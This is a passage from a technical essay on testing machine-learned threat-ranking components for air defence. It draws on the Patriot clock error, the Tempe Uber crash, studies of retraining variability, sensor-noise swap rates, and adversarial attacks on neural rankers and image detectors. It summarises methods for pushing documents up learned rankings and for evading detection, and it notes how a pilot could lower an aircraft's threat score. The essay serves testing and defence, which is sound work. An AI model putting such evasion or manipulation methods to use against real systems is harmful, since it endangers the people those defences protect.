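The clock counted tenths of a second from start-up. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the stored value of 0.1 was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 360,000 / 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds.

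The clock error alone shouldn't have mattered, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are slow by almost the same amount, the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why it did not cancel. Engineers had modified the 20-year-old software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one modification added a more accurate way to convert the time. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the engineers did not insert it in all of them. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full 0.34-second error remained in the result.

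GAO gives the effect for different running times:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The same report gives a Scud's speed as Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be nearer 575 metres. Either shift puts the missile well outside the gate. Officials said the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours.

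The Patriot's software used fixed rules and did not learn. If a tester had replayed the radar data on a freshly started system, the gate would have been in the right place every time, whether in 299 runs or 3,000. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and erased the evidence of the fault by resetting the clock to zero.

A tester can look for this kind of fault without waiting four days, by setting the clock forward to 8, 20 and 100 hours and replaying the same scene at each setting. A real endurance run is still worthwhile because other problems build up over time, such as memory the software fails to release. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

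A correct clock might not have saved the barracks. Skeel notes that people had serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### What to log for one decision

The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. External recorders were available, but American commanders did not use them because they feared one might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February their data showed the range gate shifting by 20 per cent after eight hours. If the recorder is part of the design, testers can run the system with the recorder on, and commanders do not have to choose in wartime between recording data and avoiding the risk of a shutdown.

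To reproduce one ranking, the log needs the computing settings and parameter file from the replay test, and also:

- the sensor readings, with their time stamps and order of arrival
- the state of each track filter, including its estimate, its uncertainty and any trailing window
- the uptime, stored as the clock's raw count, since a log of converted seconds could contain the very error the tester is looking for
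- anything an operator entered, such as a corrected aircraft type.

Such a list can easily omit something, so a safer design saves the component's entire memory at intervals, perhaps once a minute, along with every input since the last save. The tester then loads the saved state onto a second machine of the same type, replays the inputs and compares the scores bit by bit. If the scores differ even though the second machine passed the repeatability test, the log is incomplete.

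### Why two training runs can give two rankings

Retraining on the same data can change a ranking because training is partly random. It usually begins with random parameters and processes the examples in random order. Many developers also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Each run therefore ends with different parameters. A small training set, like Taşdemir and Atan's, may not be enough to determine which parameters are best.

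*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on data held out from training. It identifies underspecification as a key reason models behave badly in real use.

If nearly all the dangerous aircraft in the training data are both fast and close, one network may learn to rely mostly on speed and another mostly on distance. Both will pass a test made up of similar cases. But when a scene contains a fast aircraft far away and a slow one nearby, the first network will rank the fast aircraft highest and the second will rank the near one highest.

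Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured how much retrained networks disagree. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying the initial parameters, data order, dropout, or all three. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, average accuracy was about 86 per cent, with a standard deviation within each pool of at most half a percentage point. But for up to about half the test images, at least two of the near-best networks gave different answers.

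That figure is high partly because a large pool of models counts as disagreeing even if only one differs from the rest. For two networks, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb from earlier research that independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Two networks that each have an error rate of 14 per cent would then disagree on roughly 14 per cent of images. A developer who replaces one version with another should expect a disagreement rate closer to this lower figure.

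In the experiments on tables of numbers, which are closer to a threat scorer, the initial parameters caused the most disagreement. Networks that started from the same parameters but saw the data in a different order usually agreed more. Starting each retraining from the same initial parameters may therefore prevent some unnecessary swaps. Apicella and colleagues warn that recording one general seed may not be enough to reproduce a training run. They advise controlling and recording the random state for each source of randomness separately, along with the software, hardware and settings for deterministic computing.

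Retraining on new data is another source of change. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that the same procedure applied to different samples gives different models, any of which the developer might have ended up with.

A tester can measure the effect by asking the developer to train the component ten times. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the prediction range as the spread of the models' outputs for one case. If track A scores between 0.66 and 0.75 across the ten versions, and track B between 0.67 and 0.72, a margin of 0.02 between them in any one version means little. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, discuss top-k ambiguity, a measure of whether any of a set of equally good models would put a given person among the k highest scores. Applied to the ten versions with k set to 1, it identifies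 every track that at least one version would rank first.

Developers can also reduce the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes methods that correct unusual training labels, fix local biases and reconcile pairs of models that disagree. It reports that disagreement fell while accuracy remained competitive. Developers can also use the reconciled predictions to train a single simpler model.

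### Five threat scorers in a game

*Eval-PPO* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained threat scorers for a tower-defence game, in which a tower shoots at monsters approaching a base. The tower can lock on to three monsters at once. If there are more, a scorer picks the three most threatening. A separate program, the tower agent, aims and fires. The base falls after three hits, and the player wins by surviving 200 steps.

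The rule-based scorer adds terms for a monster's position, speed and health, then subtracts terms for the tower's health and ammunition, all with equal weight. The tower's terms are the same for every monster at a given moment, so they can't affect the monsters' ranking.

The learned scorers were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. One network learned to predict future reward from the whole scene. The scorer then learned to give each monster a number so that the numbers added up to that prediction, so nobody had to label the monsters by threat. Training used at most three monsters at a time.

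Sun and colleagues then kept the tower agent fixed, swapped in each scorer, and played 100 games at each of three higher limits on the number of monsters. The scorers won these percentages of their games:

| Scorer | Up to 4 monsters | Up to 5 | Up to 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 55 | 30 | 15 | 33.3 |
| Network 0 | 64 | 33 | 15 | 37.3 |
| Network 1 | 73 | 40 | 23 | 45.3 |
| Network 2 | 58 | 32 | 13 | 34.3 |
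| Network 3 | 61 | 39 | 21 | 40.3 |
| Network 4 | 69 | 38 | 10 | 39.0 |

The networks' average win rate was 39.2 per cent, about six percentage points above the rule's. The 17.84 per cent improvement that Sun and colleagues report is relative to the rule's win rate. It is also an average across networks whose results varied widely. Network 1 beat the rule by 12 percentage points, and network 2 by only one.

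Each average over 300 games has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so some of that spread is luck, and network 2 can't be distinguished from the rule. The 11-point gap between the best and worst of the five networks is probably too large to be luck alone, even after allowing for the choice of the two extremes. A test of network 1 would therefore have been a poor guide to network 2.

Sun and colleagues say they fixed the random seed at 1 and repeated each experiment five times. The five networks appear to be those repeats. If so, fixing the seed did not make training repeatable. The cause could be changes in the order of additions on the graphics processor or a random choice that the seed did not control.

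A game suits this kind of experiment because it has a clear result and a tester can play it hundreds of times. It also measures the consequences of a ranking, which a list of scores can't show. But the win rate also depends on the tower agent, and two scorers could win equally often while choosing different monsters. The table doesn't give the share of scenes in which the networks disagreed. The game also has no airliners or friendly aircraft, so there is no penalty for mistaking one for a threat. These results support the claim that separately trained scorers can differ in ways that matter, but they don't show how large the difference would be on a ship.

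### When the component learns in use

TSAS, the threat scorer with the Kalman filter, is an adaptive component. Its network gives each aircraft four probabilities, one for each severity level from low to critical. TSAS then calculates the entropy of these probabilities, which measures uncertainty from 0 to 2 bits, and converts it to a confidence figure between 0 and 1. If the network gives one level a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest equally among the other three, the confidence is 0.82, and if that probability falls to 0.92, the confidence falls to 0.74.

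When the average confidence over the last 50 observations falls below 0.8, TSAS starts retraining itself on a buffer of up to 1,000 stored observations, while a second copy, the "shadow" model, supplies the output. The update changes the network's parameters, so earlier test results apply only to the previous version. To find out why the ranking changed, a tester needs the parameters from before and after the update and the contents of the buffer.

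Nagamothu and colleagues tested this on simulated data by suddenly making every threat 40 per cent faster. TSAS recovered to 91.2 per cent accuracy within 200 samples, while a support vector machine fell to 72.1 per cent without retraining. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and the comparison doesn't show how much the learning contributed, because a support vector machine is a different kind of classifier. A comparison with a frozen copy of TSAS's own network would have shown this. The paper also gives the support vector machine's normal accuracy as 96.4 per cent in one place and 92.1 per cent in another. It reports no accuracy on the original, slower threats after the update, so TSAS may have become worse at recognising them. Nagamothu and colleagues expect the buffer to prevent this, which is plausible but needs testing.

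An update that only made the network more confident could also move harmless aircraft up the list, because of how TSAS calculates its score. The formula multiplies the largest of the four threat-level probabilities by 0.7 and adds up to 0.3 for closeness to the defended asset. As written, it uses the largest probability whichever level it belongs to, so a distant aircraft that the network is 99 per cent sure is a low threat would score at least 0.69, which falls in the "high" band.

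It is also unclear who would supply the correct labels in combat. In the simulation, a fixed set of rules labelled every trajectory. A ship has no such labels for the last 200 observations, and if the component trained on its own predictions, it could learn to repeat its mistakes.

Testing can change an adaptive component too. If a tester replays one scene 299 times with learning switched on, the replays fill the buffer and may trigger an update. The tester should switch learning off or restore the saved state before every run.

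### Freeze, release or limit the changes

The simplest choice is to freeze the parameters before testing and keep them fixed afterwards. The test evidence then stays relevant as long as the software and hardware stay the same, though the component still has hidden state. Its accuracy may fall as aircraft and tactics change.

A developer can instead collect data during use, retrain elsewhere, and install the result as a new release once it has passed the tests, but this takes time. The Army confirmed the Patriot's clock problem from Israeli data and released corrected software on 16 February, but the software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. Each software change also required shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours. On 21 February the project office had warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long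 that was. An instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the shift small. A release process needs both a fast way to deliver software and temporary instructions that are this specific.

A third option is to let the component learn but limit how far its scores can move. Suppose the designer keeps a frozen copy and holds every adapted score within 0.01 of the frozen copy's score. As with replay variation, only tracks whose frozen scores are within 0.02 of each other can then swap ranks, whatever the component learns. The limit has to apply to the total change, because if it applied only to each update, 100 updates of 0.01 could carry a score from one end of the scale to the other. However, a limit tight enough to preserve the test results may also stop the component from adapting to a new threat.

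On present evidence, tested releases look like the best choice for a component that can affect where a missile goes. Learning in use is faster, but the TSAS experiment does not establish how much accuracy that approach gains or what it loses. The developer can still run a learning copy alongside the released version, without connecting the copy to the operator's list, and use its results to decide when a new release is due.

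### Compare the old version with the new one

Software companies call disagreement between successive models churn. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that churn that brings no gain in accuracy can disrupt the systems built around the earlier model. In a combat system, it can disrupt the weapon-assignment software and the operators' habits.

A simple measure is the share of fixed scenes in which the top-ranked track changes:

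change rate = scenes with a different top track / all scenes.

The tester runs both versions on the same recordings, from the same saved state, and keeps these scenes out of the training data. Where officers agree on which track should be first, the tester also records whether each version was right. In an invented example with 1,000 scenes, officers agree on the top track in 800:

| Old version | New version | Scenes |
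|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 704 |
| Right | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same top track | 48 |
| Wrong | Wrong, different top track | 8 |

Accuracy rises from 90 to 91 per cent (720 scenes to 728). But the new version gets 16 scenes wrong that the old one got right, and someone should examine each of these before approving the release. If the top track also changes in 30 of the 200 scenes without an agreed answer, the total is 78 changes, or 7.8 per cent. Operators will notice those 30 changes, even though they are not necessarily mistakes.

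To find out how much of the change is due to chance, the developer can retrain the old version on its old data with different seeds and measure the change rate between the copies. If that rate is also about 7 or 8 per cent, the new data may have caused few of the swaps. If several launchers are available, the tester should compare the top three or four tracks as well as the first.

The same comparison works for a scorer with written rules, where editing one weight can change the rankings in many scenes. The fixed scenes need to include long running times as well as different aircraft. The Patriot's improved time conversion was a right-to-wrong change of this kind, and a comparison that rebooted the system before each recording would have missed it.

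## Measure how far small sensor changes reorder the list

Once a component gives the same output for the same input, internal state and parameters, any change in its ranking must come from the input. Sensor readings are never exact, so the input varies slightly between readings even when the aircraft do nothing new. To measure the effect, the tester alters the readings by about as much as the sensors' own errors and counts how often the list changes.

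### Why the list jumps when the scores move smoothly

Sorting depends only on which track scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Suppose track B stays at 0.69 while track A's score falls gradually from 0.71 to 0.68. A is first at 0.6901 and second at 0.6899. The list therefore changes in jumps even if the scorer is smooth, whether it is a neural network or a hand-written weighted sum.

How often two tracks swap depends on the margin and the noise. Suppose sensor errors shift each track's score by a random amount, independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The margin then varies with standard deviation √(σ² + σ²), or σ√2. The tracks swap when the errors more than cancel the margin, so

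P(swap) = Φ(−margin / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For A and B, with a margin of 0.02 and σ = 0.02, this is Φ(−0.71), or about 24 per cent per look. With σ = 0.005 it is Φ(−2.83), or about 0.2 per cent.

| Margin | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 43% | 36% | 24% |
| 0.02 | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 0.02% | practically zero |

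At a margin of 0.02, halving the noise σ from 0.01 to 0.005 makes swaps about 30 times rarer.

An operator notices the order changing from one look to the next. Two successive looks give different orders when exactly one of them has the tracks swapped. If the errors are independent, this has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.24 this is 0.36, so at one look a second the order changes about 22 times a minute. With σ = 0.005 it changes about once every three and a half minutes.

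In practice, a track filter carries part of each error over into the next estimate, so successive errors are not independent. For a given σ, the order then changes less often, but B is still ahead 24 per cent of the time. The tester should report both how often the order changes and how much of the time B is ahead, because a list that changes less often may stay in the wrong order for longer.

Errors may also affect both tracks at once. If A and B approach from the same side, a slightly misaligned radar may raise or lower both scores together, so the margin between them changes little. For errors with correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the margin is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.9, the chance of a swap falls from 24 to 1.3 per cent. If the misalignment pushes the two scores in opposite directions, the chance rises.

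### From sensor error to score noise

For a small error in one input, the noise in the score, σ, is roughly the standard deviation of that error multiplied by the slope of the scorer. The heading rule in Roux and van Vuuren's 2008 design is the cosine of an aircraft's angle off the direct line to the asset, which changes by about 0.012 per degree near 45 degrees. A heading error with a standard deviation of 1.6 degrees therefore gives σ = 0.02, and one of 0.4 degrees gives σ = 0.005. A network has no such simple slope, so the tester usually has to measure σ by perturbing the input.

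A small σ means little by itself, because dividing every score by ten would make both σ and the margins ten times smaller without changing the swap rate.

The five aircraft that Taşdemir and Atan scored show how much the chance of a swap depends on the gap between scores. If σ were 0.005, the aircraft at 0.6380 and 0.6318 would swap on 19 per cent of looks, and those at 0.6318 and 0.6279 on 29 per cent. The bomber at the top, with 0.7303, would almost never lose its place, even with σ at 0.02. That is reassuring if there is one launcher, but much less so if there are three, because the choice of targets then also depends on the order of the aircraft below the bomber.

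A model's reported accuracy doesn't give σ. The root-mean-square errors of Taşdemir and Atan's network, 0.022 to 0.085, measure how far its scores were from the target scores when the inputs were exactly as recorded. The same input always produces the same error, so this error doesn't make the list's order change back and forth.

Suppose two aircraft have target scores 0.02 apart and the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The network would put about 39 per cent of such pairs in the wrong order. But for any particular pair with fixed inputs, the order would be the same at every look, whether right or wrong. The tester has to measure sensor noise separately.

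### A distance within which no swap can happen

The swap formula gives a probability. If the scorer's maximum steepness is known, the tester can also calculate how far the inputs can move with no risk of a swap.

A scorer *f* has Lipschitz constant *L* if, for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *y*‖,

where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Now suppose each track's input moves by less than margin / (2*L*). Each score then moves by less than half the margin, so, as with replay variation, the tracks cannot swap. This assumes that each score depends only on its own track.

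For the heading rule, *L* is 1 per radian, or 0.0175 per degree. With a margin of 0.02, A and B can't swap if each course estimate moves by less than 0.57 degrees. The exact limit is 0.8 degrees, because A is 44.8 degrees off the direct line and B is 46.4, so they tie if each moves halfway towards the other. The 0.57-degree bound is lower because it uses the rule's steepest slope, which is at 90 degrees, and the rule is less steep at 45.

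When a track has several inputs in different units, the tester can divide each by the standard deviation of its sensor's error before measuring distance. *L* is then the largest change in score per standard deviation of sensor error.

A network's Lipschitz constant is harder to find. For a network with one hidden layer, like Taşdemir and Atan's, a simple upper bound is the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch a vector, multiplied by the largest factor for the output layer. If these factors were 3 and 2, *L* would be at most 6, and with a margin of 0.02 the safe distance would be 0.02 / 12, or about 0.0017 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. The true constant may be much smaller, since the two layers may not stretch the same vectors. Searching for steep slopes can instead underestimate *L*. If the steepest slope found is 2, *L* is at least 2, but the search may have missed a steeper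 one.

Some scorers have no finite *L*. If a rule adds 0.1 to the score of any aircraft flying faster than 300 metres per second, the score jumps by 0.1 at that threshold, so a speed error of a fraction of a metre per second can move an aircraft past several others in the list.

### Inputs that change in jumps

A scorer that responds smoothly to speed and heading may also take inputs that change in jumps, such as the aircraft's type. In the weighted sum that Taşdemir and Atan used to prepare their training data, type has a weight of 0.073. Changing it from the least to the most dangerous type would raise the sum by that amount, which is over three times the margin between A and B. The trained network's score may change by more or less than the sum does.

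One wrong type could produce several wrong inputs, because Taşdemir and Atan estimate missing values from related criteria and list type as related to ten of the other 25. In their simulation, the five aircraft had no recorded radar cross-section or damage capacity, and the method uses type to help estimate both.

A lost reply to an "identify friend or foe" query has a similar effect. The reply has a weight of 0.046, and if it is missing, the method estimates it from the target's type and intent. A separate criterion for uncertainty also counts missing information as a danger in itself, so losing a reply can raise an aircraft's score even if the estimate is right. This is a reasonable precaution against an unidentified aircraft, but it also means that a brief radio fault can reorder the list.

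An estimated value may be unstable, because a small change in speed can alter which past cases count as similar and make their average jump. If the estimated value is the distance to the air-defence system, an error of 15 per cent of its range moves the sum by 0.02.

Two tracks can also exchange identities. When aircraft A and B fly close together and then separate, the tracking software may attach A's new positions to B's track and B's to A's. Each track then combines one aircraft's position with the other's type, identity and history. The component can score both tracks as designed and still direct the operator to the wrong aircraft.

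### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software tracked and classified objects but did not rank threats. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published an unusually detailed record of what happened as the software's classification of her changed.

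NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes an automated driving system that detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previously tracked positions and a likely goal for that class of object. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along the lane.

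When the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history. It also assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
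| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time. Whenever the classification held for long enough, the system began to build a new history, but it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow the lane. When the classification changed, the system went back to treating her as stationary, and it never predicted that she would walk across.

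At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because the company was worried about false alarms. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up to that at 5 metres per second cubed. When it first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from her and needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. A correct prediction at that point would have left just enough room to stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres away.

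The lost history was one of several failures. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. The system's designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Keeping the history would have helped only if the software had used it to predict a crossing.

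Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American research organisation, also studied the crash in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, and counted at least six changes of classification in 5.6 seconds. They inferred from the timeline that the system was relying on individual sensors as detections appeared and not combining them. The NTSB describes a system that did combine the three sensors, giving priority to some kinds of tracking and to recent observations. The two accounts may be compatible, since a system that gives strong priority to the latest detection could behave much like one that relies on a single sensor.

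After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company replayed the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that this version would have identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result is Uber's own, and because the new version included other changes, it doesn't show how much keeping earlier positions contributed.

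Discarding the history was a written design rule, and a system with no learned parts could have the same rule. In a threat-ranking component, discarding the history could do more harm than assigning the wrong type. If the software resets the velocity to zero, the formula for the time to the closest point of approach becomes zero divided by zero. The programmer has to choose a default, and that choice may make the aircraft jump up or down the list.

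A tester can check for this by changing a track's type while keeping all its positions the same. The velocity estimate should not change. The score may change by as much as the new type justifies, but any further change needs an explanation.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Random errors partly cancel when a scorer adds up many inputs, but an adversary who controls the inputs can make every change move the score in the same direction.

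Taşdemir and Atan's 26 weights add up to 1, so an adversary who shifted every criterion by 0.01 in the harmful direction would move the weighted sum by 0.01. Independent random errors of the same size would typically move it by only 0.0027. An adversary who lowered A's score and raised B's by 0.01 each would close a margin of 0.02 between them, which random errors would almost never do. The adversary's advantage grows with the number of inputs. In an image with a million equally weighted pixels, changes chosen by an adversary have about 1,000 times the effect of random changes of the same size.

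An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a learned component give a wrong answer. Such examples show that a component that performs well with random noise can still fail when someone chooses the change. They don't show that an enemy can make that change in practice.

Recent research on ranking models mostly concerns text search, where a model sorts documents by how well they match a query. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to move a document up the list by adding or replacing a single word, choosing the word closest in meaning to the query as a whole. The most effective version selected 20 places in the document using the model's gradients, which show how strongly each part of the text affects the result. It then used the place where the word raised the score most.

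This method moved documents up in as many as 91 per cent of attempts with one model, by an average of 13 places in a list of 100, and in 59 to 65 per cent of attempts with the other. Putting the word at the start of the document, which required no knowledge of the model, moved documents up in 44 to 57 per cent of attempts.

Karmakar and colleagues counted any rise, even of one place, as a success and left out documents already in the top ten. Documents ranked about 40th to 80th were the easiest to move. The results therefore provide little evidence about the top of a list, where a change in a threat ranking matters most. Adding a word from the query may also be a fairly sensible reason for some documents to look relevant.

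Other attacks use whole generated passages and need no access to the model's internals. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli (2025) gave a language model a few examples of harmful documents and had it write new ones containing false health information. These consistently outranked accurate documents on four ranking models. *Led to Mislead* (2026) trains a language model to write text that rises in the rankings, and reports larger gains than earlier methods. *RobustMask* (2025), which proposes a defence with certified robustness, describes a general shift towards attacks that work without access to the model.

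These studies show that learned rankers can be easy to manipulate when the attacker writes every word of the input, as with a web page. An enemy pilot controls the aircraft, but the radar produces the data.

### What an attacker can do in the field

Zhang and colleagues studied this difference by imagining an enemy who wants to hide a valuable object from American sensors. They began with digital attacks on a small image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier could reduce its accuracy to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data could still reduce it to 18 per cent.

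Zhang and colleagues then attached printed patterns to a Jeep in the desert and filmed it from a drone. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detection models. When they added the patterns digitally to images, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions could disrupt detection at low altitude, but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. They estimate that the patterns would need to be at least the size of football fields to work at realistic distances.

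Simple changes sometimes reduced accuracy more than sophisticated attacks did. In a test of software that identifies speakers by voice, a sophisticated attack reduced accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, while slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. In a simulated radar test, small reflectors placed on vehicles reduced a detector's performance score from 57 to 32, but retraining the detector on similar images raised the score to 56.

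The study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American military systems than academic research implies, and that combining different sensors reduces the risk further. This is good evidence against assuming that every digital attack will work on a battlefield. But Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects. They did not examine decoys or an attacker who has broken into the computer network and can change the data directly. Decoys are an obvious concern for a threat-ranking component, because a false track with a score of 0.8 would go to the top of the list and might be assigned the only launcher.

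Their argument about video also doesn't fully apply to ranking. They calculate that if errors in different frames are independent, a detector would still see a vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average under an attack that succeeds on 99 per cent of frames. A few correct frames may be enough to follow a vehicle, but a system that assigns a launcher at a particular moment needs the correct order at that moment.

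A hand-written scorer is no safer than a learned one against an enemy who knows its rules. Under the heading rule, a pilot can lower the aircraft's score by approaching at an angle and turning in late. The tester should therefore start with what an opponent can physically change, such as course, speed, altitude, radar emissions and identification replies, and search for the smallest change that moves a dangerous aircraft down the list. A search only for odd patterns in the network's inputs may miss tactics that any competent pilot would try.

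### Running the test

For ordinary sensor noise, the procedure is:

1. Choose a set of scenes that includes close scores as well as easy ones. Before each run, restore the saved state and switch off any learning.
2. List the stated error of every sensor, and find out what the figure means. An "accuracy of 50 metres" could be one standard deviation or a limit that holds 95 per cent of the time, which makes σ about half as large.
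3. Draw random errors of that size and add them to the raw readings, so that they pass through the track filter in the usual way. If only the scorer is available, use the filter's own estimate of its uncertainty.
4. Run the scene perhaps 1,000 times with different errors, and save the scores as well as the rankings.
5. Compare each ranking with the one from the unperturbed scene.

Simulated scenes are best for this test because the objects' true positions are known. A recording already contains one set of sensor errors, so adding more makes the total noise too large. The recorded order may also result from an error. Recordings are still needed to check whether the simulated errors resemble real ones.

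The tester should report three results. The swap rate is the share of pairs whose order has changed. Ten tracks make 45 pairs, so one reversed pair gives a swap rate of 2.2 per cent. The other two are how often the top track changes and how often the top three contain a different set of tracks. The following examples, which all start from the order ABCDEFGHIJ, show why the swap rate is not enough:

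| New order | Swap rate | New top track? | Different top three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACDEFGHIJ | 2.2% | Yes | No |
| ABDCEFGHIJ | 2.2% | No | Yes |
| ABCDEJIHGF | 22.2% | No | No |

The last list has by far the highest swap rate, but with three launchers or fewer, those swaps may not change which aircraft the system engages. If there are five launchers, the top five matter more than the top three.

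Testers should report results for each scene as well as an average, because an average over many easy scenes can hide one in which the top two tracks swap constantly. A thousand runs of one scene give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for a swap rate of 24 per cent, but they don't show how often tracks would swap in a scene with different aircraft.

The tester can use the swap formula to check whether the scores vary smoothly. The tester measures the noise in A's and B's scores and the correlation between them, calculates the expected swap rate, and compares it with the observed rate. If the formula gives 0.2 per cent but the tracks swap on 5 per cent of runs, the scores are probably not varying smoothly. A plot of A's scores may show two separate clusters, one on each side of a threshold.

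Inputs that change in jumps need separate tests. The tester changes one aircraft's type, removes an identification reply, blanks out a reading or exchanges the identities of two tracks, and records the effect of each. The tester should weight these results by how often each event happens in use. If a reply goes missing on 2 per cent of looks and its loss always swaps A and B, missing replies cause about nine times as many swaps as smooth noise with σ = 0.005, and reducing the radar's noise would be a poor use of money.

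Testers can run the same perturbations through a hand-written scorer for comparison. If both scorers swap the same pairs at about the same rate, those aircraft may be too similar for the sensors to separate. If only the learned scorer swaps them, its developer has reason to investigate.

### When the list should change

A component that always listed tracks alphabetically would have a swap rate of zero, so the tester also needs scenes in which the right order changes, for example because A turns away or B accelerates towards the asset.

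In a simulation, the tester can run the component on the true positions and velocities and note when the order changes. With noisy readings, the component should make the same change soon afterwards. The tester records the delay and how often the change fails to appear. If the order changes while the true situation stays the same, noise caused the swap.

Filtering out more noise slows the response to real changes. After a sudden change in speed, a simple filter with a gain of 0.4 registers 40 per cent of the change after one reading, 64 per cent after two and 78 per cent after three. If B has to show 70 per cent of the change before it overtakes A, the list stays wrong until the third reading, which may come 12 seconds after the change. At 250 metres per second, B covers 3 kilometres in that time. A lower gain would reduce the swap rate but lengthen the delay, so neither figure is much use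 without the other.

If two aircraft have nearly equal true scores, such as 0.701 and 0.700, or if officers disagree about their order, there is no right order. The tester should count swaps between such aircraft separately from swaps that put a clearly less dangerous aircraft first.

A new classification can also be a good reason to reorder the list. If an operator corrects an aircraft's type from airliner to bomber, the aircraft should probably move up at once. In Tempe, too, "bicycle" was closer to the truth than "vehicle". The software could have accepted the new classification and kept the object's earlier recorded locations, because reclassifying an object does not change where it has been.

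## Test whether other tracks change the order of two unchanged ones

A threat-ranking system can change the order of two tracks even when their own data stay the same. For example, tracks A and B might swap places when a new aircraft appears at the edge of the radar's range. To test for this, the tester holds the data for A and B fixed, changes something else in the scene, and checks whether the two tracks keep their order.

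### Scoring each track alone or against the scene

Some components score each track independently of the others. Under Roux and van Vuuren's heading rule, an aircraft's score depends only on its course and the asset's location, so a new aircraft can't change it. Other components score each track relative to the others, for example by comparing its speed with the highest speed on the radar. If a faster aircraft appears, every score may change.

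Scene-relative scoring often arises because the criteria have different units. Adding metres per second to kilometres is meaningless, so the formula first converts each criterion to a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest and highest values in the scene are convenient end points for that scale.

The formula in the following example gives speed and closeness equal weight and rescales each to its range in the scene. Speed scores run from 0 for the slowest aircraft to 1 for the fastest, and closeness scores run from 0 for the farthest to 1 for the nearest.

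| Track | Speed (m/s) | Distance (km) | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| B | 250 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| C | 200 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 800 | 40 | not present | 0.50 |

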